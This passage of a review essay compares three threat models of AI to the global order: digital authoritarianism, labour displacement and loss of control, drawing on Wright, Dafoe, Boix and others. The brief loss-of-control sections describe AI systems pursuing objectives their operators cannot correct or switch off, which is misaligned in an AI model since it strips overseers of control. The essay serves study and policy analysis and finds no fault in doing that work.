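# Medium-term and long-term risks of AI to the global order: loss of control, labour displacement and authoritarian control compared

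## The three threat models and the order they are said to threaten

Research on AI and the global order examines how AI could shift power among states and change the rules and institutions that govern them. Most of it concerns three dangers. Authoritarian governments may use AI to watch and direct their citizens closely enough to stay in power without giving up economic growth. Machines may replace workers faster than new work absorbs them, and those who lose out may destabilize their own states. AI systems may also come to act in ways that no person or government can reliably correct or stop. Each is a threat model, meaning an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. An older view holds that ordinary rivalry between states is a greater danger than any of the three, and that AI mostly raises the stakes of that rivalry.

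### Wright's three bundles

Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who studies AI and politics, made an early attempt to sort the dangers. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order*, his 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, named two themes that had dominated the debate: the fear of a machine that escapes human control, and the worry that a new industrial revolution would replace human workers. Wright added a third, authoritarian control, which he thought almost everyone had missed. In 2019 he presented all three as "bundles" of challenges in *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, a volume he edited for the US Air Force's Air University Press.

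The neglected set of risks concerned competition between political regimes. For decades most political theorists had believed that a government had to free its people to grow rich. Wright argued that AI-aided surveillance and censorship offer large industrial states a plausible way to grow rich while keeping control of their people. He called this system digital authoritarianism and argued that other states might buy or copy it.

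Wright used the heading "nth Industrial Revolution" for everything AI does to production, from driverless taxis to hospitals to drones. (The "nth" is a joke about the label "fourth industrial revolution", which has been around since the 1940s.) He was fairly relaxed about these effects. A driver who loses work to a self-driving car seemed to him not much different from a shop assistant who loses it to Amazon, and he saw little sign so far that AI would be more disruptive than earlier technologies.

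The last group concerned the "singularity", the idea that accelerating progress will produce an AI that exceeds human intelligence and escapes control. Such a system might destroy humanity, on purpose or by accident, or bring an age of plenty.

Wright separated these threats partly because each needs its own policies. Displaced workers need welfare and retraining, sector by sector. Competition between regimes requires democracies to stay robust at home and compete for influence in undecided states without setting off a spiral of fear. For the singularity, he could offer only the example of nuclear weapons, which states have managed with care, luck and imperfect success, since North Korea still acquired them. He also thought that people who argue over how much AI matters, or how urgently, often have different threats in mind and so "talk past one another". Someone who points out that societies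 have absorbed new machines before has not answered someone who fears extinction, though both may believe they are arguing about the same risk.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an Oxford economics paper, still found political and economic risks "overshadowed by fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots". Wright, by contrast, thought that economic upheaval already had its share of attention and that only the political regimes were neglected.

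Later writers have mostly split the singularity into separate concepts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The term's meaning varies. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes experts who disagree on whether AGI is decades away or already here, and mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended.

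*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control, because operators who notice the fault in time can still correct the system or switch it off. The definition is broader than Wright's singularity because it does not require superintelligence.

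Wright's 2019 volume implies an order in which the bundles would arrive, but does not rank them by importance. That order may no longer hold. Failure in any one of them, he wrote, "would be catastrophic", and he gave the political regimes most of his pages because others had examined them least. Digital authoritarianism was already under way, since China was building its core components and other governments had begun to buy or emulate them. Industrial disruption was also starting, but Wright expected most of the next five years to be spent on pilot projects and assembling data. The singularity came last, because it might happen this century but nobody knew when or whether it would, and "plenty of other fish also need frying, and a lot sooner". In *AI & Global Governance*, a post for the United Nations University, Wright (2018) had judged superintelligence "likely at least a couple decades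 away".

### What counts as the global order

A harm can be terrible for the people who suffer it and still leave the global order intact, so the comparison needs a definition of that order. Wright collects four, and they do not quite describe the same object. The political scientist Andrew Heywood's textbook puts power at the centre: world order is the distribution of power among states and other key actors, which gives rise to fairly stable patterns of behaviour. John Ruggie, a scholar of international institutions, wrote in 1982 about shared expectations. His subject was the "international regime", meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area, such as trade. (A political regime, in Wright's first bundle, is something else: the way a single country governs itself.)

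For Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, an order rests on both commonly accepted rules that limit what states may do and a balance of power that enforces restraint when the rules fail. He also included a belief about justice, since every civilisation has its own idea of which arrangements are legitimate. Wright's working definition combines expectations, from Ruggie, with power, from Heywood. It also counts the financial system, the UN and even a region such as Catalonia as parts of the order.

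These definitions share enough to treat the global order as the distribution of power among states and other major actors, together with the institutions and rules around which their expectations converge. To describe a threat to that order, a threat model must explain how harm within a country or a laboratory would go on to affect it.

Wright uses interwar Germany as an example of a domestic harm that spread to the international order. Economic collapse left millions of Germans without work or savings, which helped bring to power a government that repudiated the 1919 peace settlement and then went to war. Those actions, rather than the hardship itself, broke the order.

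A technical failure could affect the global order more directly. International relations scholars call the system of states "anarchic", meaning only that no authority above the states makes and enforces law. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy, with itself at the top. It also warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in a race for superintelligence. If that happened, an engineering mistake inside one company or ministry would determine how power is distributed for everyone, and the actor at the top might not be a state.

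### Dafoe's four clusters

Wright's scheme has an awkward joint. Drones and arms races sit in the same bundle as taxi drivers and hospitals, because all of them involve new means of production. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who studied great-power conflict before moving to Google DeepMind, cuts the material differently. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, distinguishes four clusters of extreme risk:

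- inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism;
- great-power war;
- the problems of control, alignment and political order;
- the erosion of values through competition.

Wright treats lost jobs and stronger autocrats as separate risks because their remedies differ. Dafoe groups them together because the first may cause the second. If workers' share of income falls, the rough equality that supports democracy may decline too, while surveillance and autonomous weapons make authoritarian rule more durable. Both groupings are reasonable, and the choice between them depends partly on whether job losses do strengthen autocrats.

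War is a separate cluster of risks. AI might make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage, reward whoever strikes first, or shift power so quickly that a declining state prefers to fight early. None of these requires loss of control over AI, labour displacement or authoritarian control.

Value erosion, the least familiar item on the list, occurs when competition pushes people to give up something they care about because it hurts their performance in a high-stakes contest. Safety is the usual example, but Dafoe extends the point to privacy, equality and competitive markets. He cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, prepared for an appearance before the US Congress. If asked about breaking up the company, Zuckerberg planned to say that this would strengthen Chinese firms, using the rivalry between the US and China as an argument against regulating a US monopoly.

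In an earlier essay published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe called dangers of this sort structural, to distinguish them from misuse and accidents. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, the blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to find one person who could have prevented them by behaving better. Wright discusses spirals of insecurity between states, but Dafoe treats competition as a source of catastrophe in its own right. His list is therefore the natural starting point for anyone who thinks rivalry is the main problem.

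### Medium term and long term

The common habit of sorting these dangers by date, with surveillance and unemployment now and loss of control later, causes confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up at least four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. Their example is a dispute over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent.

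Technology is a better basis than dates for defining the near, medium and long term. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, partly takes this approach. It defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Under these definitions, near-term AI could still be in use after long-term AI arrives. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s, so software installed in one today could still be choosing targets a generation from now. If the early estimates the paper reports are correct, human-level AI could arrive within 25 years of the paper's publication, before those bombers retire.

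A medium-term danger, in this sense, comes from the spread of systems that exist or nearly exist, while a long-term danger requires AI well beyond present systems. Either could arrive early or late. Digital authoritarianism is a medium-term danger because face recognition, automated censorship and large databases are already in use. Labour displacement fits both categories, since existing systems can replace some clerks and drivers, but the most widespread job losses may require AGI. Loss of control is long-term in Wright's version, but less clearly so under the broader definition, which a badly supervised system of ordinary ability could meet.

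The boundary also moves as the technology improves, and deciding what is "close to existing" takes judgement. Someone who expects AGI in two years will class some risks as medium-term that a sceptic would class as long-term, but both can see that they disagree about how close the technology is.

### Kinds of evidence

The three threat models differ a good deal in how much evidence there is for them. Social scientists can study the history of surveillance states and automated factories. The most convincing studies use past data to identify causal effects. Researchers compare places or periods that received a technology, for reasons unrelated to the outcome of interest, with others that did not. A good study of this kind can establish that robots reduced employment in certain regions over certain years, but not whether the next technology will do the same.

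Correlations are easier to find, but also easier to misread. Wright mentions the "democratic peace", the well-known pattern that democracies have hardly ever fought one another. This would be worrying if AI helped autocracies to multiply, but the peace could be due either to democracy itself or to something that tends to accompany it, such as wealth or a shared alliance. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information, perhaps about automation, and comparing their answers. They can identify a cause, but the effect they measure is an opinion on a questionnaire, which is weaker evidence about how people vote and weaker still about whether countries go to war.

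There is little evidence on loss of control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* acknowledges that "there is little direct historical or empirical evidence" on how conflict affects its likelihood. Researchers partly fill this gap with laboratory tests, in which they put an AI system in an invented situation and record what it does. A test can prove that a behaviour is possible without proving that it is common outside the laboratory. Real incidents are less artificial, but they become public haphazardly, and attempts to collect them are recent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" that dates from February 2026.

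Much of the remaining argument relies on historical analogy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its irreversible global risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and to fifty years of computing for its continuity. Each comparison suggests a different level of alarm, so the conclusion depends heavily on which one is chosen. Makrehchi takes comfort in the fact that societies eventually learned to govern earlier disruptions. That is true, but the historical record could not include a disruption that left no survivors.

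Dafoe models an AI race as a war of attrition, in which two players keep raising the risk they will bear until one withdraws. On standard assumptions, each player sacrifices, on average, a third of what the prize is worth to them. If a leader believes that winning would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, that sacrifice is equivalent to a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. Dafoe therefore infers that a rational leader should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. The figure is a deduction from theory and depends on its assumptions, including that both leaders are rational and understand the game. Dafoe suspects that real leaders, who may be overconfident or feel their honour is at stake, could do worse.

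Most of the dates in this debate come from forecasts. Dafoe quotes a 2021 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave broadly human-level AI an 8 per cent chance within ten years and 22 per cent within twenty, and thought it more likely than not by 2060. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* questions whether respondents to such surveys, who are mostly computer scientists, have any special skill at predicting when such AI will arrive, and suggests that there may be no experts on this subject.

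## The case that AI strengthens authoritarian rule

Some repressive governments grew their economies quickly for a time, but Wright held that authoritarianism had always meant stagnation in the long run. He meant stagnation in income per head in large industrial countries, and he excluded Singapore as a tiny city-state with an extraordinary first leader. Before AI, he had seen no clear way for China to get beyond middle income without opening up further, but he thought AI might offer one.

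Wright thought that political control and bad central planning had both held back the Soviet economy, and that AI might reduce the damage from each. Software can block political talk while letting through the information on prices, chemistry and engineering that firms need, so censorship does less economic damage. Planners with enough data might also anticipate markets, as Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has argued. The planning claim looks weaker, because planners often get their data from officials whose careers depend on the figures, while Alibaba gets its data from people spending their own money.

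Wright did not estimate how much growth AI would add, and he conceded that the system might eventually fail. He claimed only that a government could reasonably aim for it. Even if a country got stuck at middle income, it would still have powerful tools for dealing with the resulting discontent.

### From phone data to arrests

Collecting surveillance data has become much cheaper. Feldstein (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, says that 1 per cent of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, the secret police. People now buy and carry the devices that record where they go and whom they talk to. Image recognition has also improved. In 2012 researchers trained a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, on 1.2 million labelled photographs and roughly halved the error rate on the hardest object-recognition test of the day. Wright thought the advances that followed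 suited surveillance particularly well, because machines had become good at picking out faces, voices and patterns in large databases.

Such data are hard to use alone. A program may detect that certain people switch off their phones on Thursday evenings, but it cannot determine what that means without labels, which are the known answers for a set of examples. Wright (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, therefore distinguished "broad data", the trail that people leave on devices and platforms, from "ground truth" data such as tax returns, medical files, police records and bank statements. The ground truth data act as labels for the broad data.

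A tax office that knows which of 100,000 people cheated can train a program on their phone data, then use it to estimate who else is cheating. A Chinese lender, Smart Finance, reportedly predicted whether borrowers were creditworthy from details such as typing speed and battery charge. Police could use the same method to list possible dissidents by training the program on arrests instead of bad loans.

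Governments usually hold official records or decide who may see them. Wright thought this gave authoritarian states an advantage, because a democracy can forbid anyone to combine these records with other data, while an autocracy has no reason to. He advised democracies to keep the two kinds of data apart, although the usual advice is that data are most useful when integrated. He also pointed out that closely monitoring one population can train systems for use on others. China's surveillance of Xinjiang, where it has held an estimated million or more Muslims in re-education camps, would therefore be useful to the state well beyond the region.

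Police in at least two autocracies have combined personal data from many sources. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines biometric, medical, utility, location and phone data with records of second-hand cars. Moscow's Sfera began as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition and draws on passport and public-service databases. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some past protesters also reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a demonstration.

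There is less evidence that AI helps authoritarian governments predict dissent. Wright compared such prediction to medical software that finds a disease before symptoms appear, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine-learned forecasts, determine whom the Xinjiang system marks for detention. The authorities gather information with advanced computer vision, then apply crude and sometimes absurd criteria to it, including changes in facial expression. Dissent is also harder to label than tax fraud, because an arrest for subversion shows what the police did and may be poor evidence of what the arrested person intended.

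A government can still do a lot by combining data, even without forecasting anything. Feldstein imagines a one-party state that cannot afford mass arrests and fears they would provoke a backlash. The state maps opposition networks from social media and private messages, detains a few organisers, and watches for crowds. The Chinese platform WeChat already offered maps of crowd density when he wrote. Censors can then remove posts that would bring people onto the streets and leave most other conversation alone.

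Deterrence, the last step, does not require accuracy. People who think someone may be watching will often censor themselves, and Wright considered this self-censorship perhaps the Stasi's most important means of discipline. He also suggested that people who act loyal may become loyal. His examples were seat-belt laws, which changed attitudes to seat belts, and the Chinese practice of making American prisoners in the Korean War set out a political position.

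Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, agree that fear secures more obedience than monitoring alone could. But they doubt that fear produces conviction, and cite the economist Timur Kuran's idea of "preference falsification", in which people feign support and hide their grievances. If Kuran is right, a ruler will have trouble telling whether a quiet population is content or angry.

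### What rulers don't know, and whom they have to trust

Censorship makes it harder for opponents to organise, but it also hides what people think from rulers. Rulers who cannot see discontent may be overthrown when a small incident triggers unrest, as happened in East Germany and Tunisia. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that authoritarian governments therefore set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials can see, to learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

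In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that machine learning could solve this problem. The wish to concentrate all information in one place had handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, but he thought it might become their decisive advantage. A system that reads everyone's messages could, in principle, discover a grievance before anyone voices it in public.

Rulers have also long had to worry about the loyalty of the people who carry out repression. Soldiers who can put down a revolt can also stage one, and the more a ruler relies on them, the more they can demand. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem because the soldiers, who act as the ruler's agents, have aims of their own. Feldstein argued that AI eases this problem by replacing many of the agents, and that it costs less than they do.

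Feldstein's own figures show that the danger from insiders had already shrunk. Coups accounted for 48.6 per cent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but only 13 per cent between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and lost elections became the most common causes. Feldstein concluded that autocrats should put their resources into controlling crowds and rigging elections, and that AI is useful for both. This conclusion is reasonable, but it makes the argument about disloyal soldiers less important than it first appears.

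Automation has not replaced the police. In targeted districts of Xinjiang, the authorities built police stations every few hundred feet and staffed them with tens of thousands of security agents. The region reportedly budgeted over $1 billion for security projects in the first three months of 2017, up from $27 million in all of 2015. Feldstein considers this cheap compared with an equivalent system without AI, but does not say what that system would cost.

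Iran fits the argument less well. Its government installed AI-equipped street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that when millions of people joined the uprising of January 2026, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. AI has not removed a ruler's need for people willing to shoot when crowds are that large.

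Officials can also use the software for their own ends, so a ruler who relies on it instead of soldiers still has a principal-agent problem. During the pandemic, Chinese citizens needed a green code on their phones to travel. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

### The limits of 2019 and what is left of them

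In 2019, Wright described two technical limits of AI. It was poor at understanding context, so it might not be able to tell whether a baby in a picture was holding a toothbrush or a gun. It also needed vast amounts of labelled data, and what it learned in one setting did not transfer well to another. Both limits meant employing many people to label data and supply common sense. Wright expected any surveillance system to remain only partly automated for the foreseeable future, and he counted China's cheap labour for labelling as a strength.

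Large language models have removed much of the labour that censorship and surveillance once required. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, and current ones can follow a long conversation, recognise sarcasm, and often work out a new euphemism from the messages around it. Many can also interpret pictures. A censor can describe a forbidden topic in a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of examples. Models can also transcribe calls, translate minority languages and summarise files, which once took many staff.

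Governments that use AI models still need reliable data on what people think and do, as well as people to make arrests. A model may interpret a message perfectly and still offer no good way to predict whether its sender will join a protest next year.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think another limit is permanent, because real opponents are rare. Suppose that one citizen in 10,000 is a threat to the regime, and that a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of innocent people. In a population of one million, the system catches 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat. The police can raise the threshold for suspicion and miss more opponents, or lower it and harass more innocent people.

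Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the false-alarm rate fell from one in a hundred to one in 10,000, the system would flag about 100 innocent people alongside the 99 threats. Alternatively, a second check that was also 99 per cent accurate, applied only to the people already flagged, would leave 98 threats and about 100 innocent people, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat human review as a bottleneck, but language models could do much of the reviewing. However, both checks would probably draw on the same joined file and so repeat some of the same errors.

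Their point about adaptation is more durable. People who learn which signals the police look for will stop sending them. In November 2022 Chinese demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words to detect.

False alarms also matter only as much as they hurt the ruler, so an inaccurate system may be good enough to repress a minority but still be dangerous for the ruler to use on a whole country. In Xinjiang the leadership accepted an enormous number of false alarms, and most of the people who suffered belonged to a minority. Pandemic controls affected everyone, and arbitrary red codes and long lockdowns fed the anger behind the protests of 2022. On December 7 Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, though it later detained some of the protesters.

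### The feedback objection

The main theoretical objection comes from *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), which argues that AI feeds autocrats' own distortions back to them. Every government tries to find out whether its policies worked. Democratic leaders learn about their mistakes, however imperfectly, from elections, newspapers and opposition parties. Autocrats depend more on reports from officials who want promotion and on citizens who are afraid to speak.

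Machine learning can make police prejudice worse. If the police train a program on past arrests, it will direct them towards the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the suspicion. The same thing happens in democracies, but there the people affected can protest or go to court with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the software reproduces the officials' prejudice, so the error may be invisible to everyone who could correct it.

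Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. He found that self-censorship badly damages the training data. A system trained only on what people dare to post is poor at recognising what they might say in a crisis. In his simulations, adding more data of the same kind barely helped.

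But Yang also found that the model became significantly more accurate when he added Chinese-language posts on similar subjects from Twitter, which was uncensored. Farrell infers that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on free speech elsewhere. They can probably get that speech more easily now, because developers train language models on much of the open web, including Chinese written abroad. A censor who adapts one of these models also gets a good deal of uncensored speech, unless the developer has filtered it out.

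This solves only part of the problem. Recognising a subversive sentence does not reveal how many people privately agree with it, and posts from abroad are a weak guide to opinion in a provincial Chinese city. A better AI system also won't help a leader whose subordinates are afraid to pass on its results. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, sets out a formal model of how this happens. In the model, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he later falls from power. He therefore comes to value loyalty over competence in his subordinates, and his decisions get worse. If AI makes repression easier, the model gives some reason to expect more rulers to end up badly informed.

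Defenders of Wright's argument can reply that a ruler does not need to know what everyone thinks, because preventing opponents from organising may be enough. The Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 despite some disastrous failures of information. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI can bring autocracies growth than against the claim that it can help them keep control. An autocrat could use AI to stay in office for decades while governing badly, and such a regime might be more dangerous to its neighbours than a well-informed one.

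### Three routes to the global order

Digital authoritarianism could spread to other countries even if it eventually fails. Wright points out that communism and fascism collapsed only after governments had thoroughly tried them. If leaders merely believe that it works, they will feel less pressure to liberalise. This matters most in countries whose political direction is still undecided, which Wright calls swing states. These countries can also adopt it cheaply because their citizens already own smartphones.

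China began exporting surveillance and censorship equipment early. Wright listed reports of it in Ethiopia, Iran, Russia, Zambia and Zimbabwe, while Thailand and Vietnam took up China's approach to filtering the internet. Feldstein adds a national image database for Zimbabwe and "safe cities" in Pakistan. He expects customers who depend on Chinese technology to come under pressure to align their policies with Beijing's interests. But a country can buy cameras without adopting China's system of government, and Argentina, a democracy, was also a customer. Data on the buyers is needed to tell whether the exports have changed how those countries are governed.

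In Wright's 2019 volume, the political scientist Jaclyn Kerr describes a Russian alternative to China's model that relies less on technical censorship and more on manipulating what people read. She thinks many governments would find it easier to copy. If they did, the world would be less free, but AI would be a smaller cause of that than if they had copied China.

The second route is through foreign policy, and contributors to Wright's volume disagree about its effects. Benjamin Chang suggests that tighter digital control could make China more assertive, partly because its leaders would be more confident and would depend on the support of fewer people. Kacie Miura expects public opinion, rival factions and quarrelling ministries to constrain those leaders less, but thinks they could use that freedom either to cooperate with other countries or to confront them. Rachel Esplin Odell rejects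 the assumption that domestic repression leads to an ambitious foreign policy. She argues that the party is authoritarian because it is insecure about its hold on power, and that its foreign policy largely supports the status quo.

No one in this exchange has much direct evidence, since no state has yet had the degree of control they discuss. Miura seems to take the safest position, which is that a leader who need not fear nationalist crowds can escalate a crisis but can also back down from one. Wright adds that a government that runs its cities through vast digital systems gives its rivals a tempting target. If someone switched off those systems in a city such as Chongqing during a crisis, Beijing might take it as an attempt to overthrow the regime.

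The third route is a fall in the number of democracies, which matters if democracies keep the peace among themselves. Wright draws on the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who described waves of democratisation, each followed by a reversal. The first wave produced some 29 democracies, but only 12 remained by 1942. The second peaked at 36 in 1962, then fell to 30. Each reversal also brought a new kind of dictatorship, with fascism emerging in the 1920s and bureaucratic military regimes in Latin America in the 1960s. Wright thinks a third reversal began around 2006 and that its new kind of dictatorship is digital authoritarianism.

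The democratic peace applies to pairs of states, so the number of pairs it covers falls faster than the number of democracies. If the number of democracies falls from 29 to 12, a drop of 59 per cent, the number of pairs falls from 406 to 66, a drop of 84 per cent. Most of the lost pairs were never likely to fight, because the countries were far apart or had nothing to fight over. Losing one democracy next to a rival could matter more than losing several remote ones.

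## The case that displaced labour will unsettle states

A country can remain a democracy and still stop supporting the international order, for example by raising tariffs or leaving treaties. AI might lead democracies to do this if it replaces workers faster than new work absorbs them. The argument is a chain with five links:

1. Automation: AI takes over tasks that people used to do for pay.
2. Loss: some of those people lose jobs, wages or status.
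3. Backlash: they turn against governing parties or open trade.
4. Policy change: governments change course to win them back, or lose office to parties that will.
5. Erosion: the international order loses the support of states that used to uphold it.

The chain can break at any point. Workers who lose their jobs may stop voting, or a government may compensate them and keep trade open. If automation went ahead and each of the four later steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 24 per cent chance of happening. In Wright's example of interwar Germany, hardship did lead to the collapse of an order, but the hardship came from an economic depression rather than a new technology.

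Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, suggest that many people wrongly blame foreign trade when they lose work to software. Technological change is complicated and hard to see, people readily blame outsiders, and some politicians gain more by attacking imports and immigrants than by attacking computers. If so, a government could raise tariffs without helping the workers who demanded them, and their anger might last. But Gallego and Kurer also think that technology has created more winners than losers, and that the winners tend to support the status quo.

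### How automation can raise or lower employment

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may be able to do. Gallego and Kurer describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation moves tasks from people to machines while other innovations create new tasks for people. Automation reduces the labour needed for a given amount of output, which is the displacement effect. Cheaper output offsets this effect by leading customers to buy more, and the new tasks offset it by requiring workers.

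Suppose 1,000 people process claims in an insurance industry and AI takes over 30 per cent of their work. The same number of claims then needs only 700 people, while checking the software's decisions creates 100 new jobs. If cheaper insurance increases the number of claims by 20 per cent, the industry needs 840 people to process claims and 100 to check decisions, a net loss of 60 jobs. If claims increase by 40 per cent, it needs 980 people to process them and 100 to check decisions, a net gain of 80 jobs. Employment breaks even when claims grow by about 29 per cent.

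Some workers can lose out even when total employment rises. When the industry gains 80 jobs, it still needs 20 fewer people to process claims, and those 20 may not have the skills to check software. Backlash depends on how many people lose out and where they live, which total employment doesn't measure.

Acemoglu and Restrepo were particularly worried about "so-so" innovations, which make it easier to replace workers than to create new tasks for them. A technology that is hardly cheaper than the workers it replaces is a danger, because prices barely fall and customers have little reason to buy more. If the price of insurance did not fall, the industry in the example would employ 800 people.

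Gallego and Kurer describe a model in which the economy tends to correct itself. When machines replace too many workers, wages fall, so firms have less reason to automate and more reason to find new uses for people. They report that this is the model's explanation for why mass technological unemployment has not happened in the past.

The correction becomes harder as machines do more of the work. If AI took over 90 per cent of claims processing, the number of claims would have to grow ninefold to preserve employment, even with the 100 checking jobs. If AI took over all the work, including the checking, no increase in demand would bring the jobs back. People would need to find other work that AI could not do as well or as cheaply.

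Economists who accept this framework still make very different forecasts. The literature review in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) traces the sharpest disagreements to the share of tasks AI can do, how widely firms adopt it, and how much they must invest in other things to benefit from it. Acemoglu's forecasting model separates easy-to-learn tasks, where a machine's answer can be checked objectively, from hard ones that require judgement about context. Economists who classify more work as easy will expect larger effects.

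### Why the kind of work matters to democracy

In *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (2019), the political scientist Carles Boix makes the main historical case that changes in work can determine whether a democracy succeeds or fails. He argues that capitalism has taken several forms, which differ mainly in the kind of worker that owners of capital need. He names them after Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley.

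In nineteenth-century Manchester, factories replaced skilled artisans with low-paid, unskilled workers. Boix reports in a later paper, *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), that labour's share of British national income fell from around 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and that British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. Property owners feared what a poor majority would do with the vote, and mostly refused to grant it. Even in 1914, only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections in which all men could vote.

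Detroit's assembly lines needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Average annual pay in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 by 1924. In industrial countries, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.5 in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 in the middle of the twentieth. Boix thinks these changes made democracy safer, because a majority living comfortably had less reason to take property from the rich.

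Silicon Valley's computers helped highly educated workers and replaced many people who did routine work in factories and offices. Labour productivity in the United States doubled between 1975 and 2016, but median earnings stayed flat. Boix argues that many of the workers who lost out first dropped out of politics, then found politicians after the 2008 financial crisis who promised to undo globalisation. His history covers most of the chain from displaced labour to political instability, but he infers causes from broad trends. He acknowledges that other scholars put more weight on cultural change or trade.

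His theory is that people accept democracy when losing an election would hurt them less than preventing one. Inequality makes losing more harmful to the rich, since a poorer majority will vote for higher taxes. Economic growth makes losing less harmful, because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. Automation in a wealthy country could therefore weaken democracy by widening inequality but also strengthen it by raising incomes.

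Boix expects income to matter more. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), he counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship, none in a country with income above $10,000 per head in 1996 dollars. He also expects elections to help a democracy recover, because politicians who ignore displaced workers may lose office. This "re-equilibration", as he calls it, could involve retraining, public spending or limits on the technology.

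This record is reassuring, but it may not extend to advanced AI, because every rich democracy in it had an economy that needed most people's labour. Boix considers a future of full automation, in which all income from production goes to the owners of capital, but no past case resembles it. Boix credits Detroit's technology for the fall in inequality, while other scholars credit wars and trade unions. If they are right, technology determines less than he thinks, and much depends on whether workers are organised.

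Boix worries more about who influences politicians. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households provided 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. If AI makes the owners of capital richer still, they could use their money to block policies that displaced workers want. Firms that need few employees would also have less reason to support public spending on schools and hospitals.

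*AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a feedback loop between inequality and weakened democracy. Stephanie Bell studies AI and work at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. They argue that inequality gives elites more influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. A democracy weakened in this way is less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality increases again. In a summary published by the Brookings Institution, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), they warn that mass displacement by AI could speed up the loop and leave society in a new equilibrium, with far wider income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens.

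A feedback loop between inequality and weakening democracy can level off. Suppose AI raises an index of inequality by 10 points, and each rise weakens democracy enough to cause a further rise half as large. The total increase would approach 20 points. If each further rise were as large as the last, the total would keep growing. Bell and Korinek don't estimate which case is closer to the truth, and the "multiplier effects" they describe are compatible with the milder one.

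Bell and Korinek partly agree with Boix, who expects elections to correct the damage unless the shock is too sudden or too large. They fear that kind of shock, but they also think governments can prevent the damage by encouraging AI that assists workers, strengthening unions, and ending tax rules that favour machines over employees. If paid work became scarce anyway, they favour distributing income without requiring people to work for it.

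### Poor countries and the export route to growth

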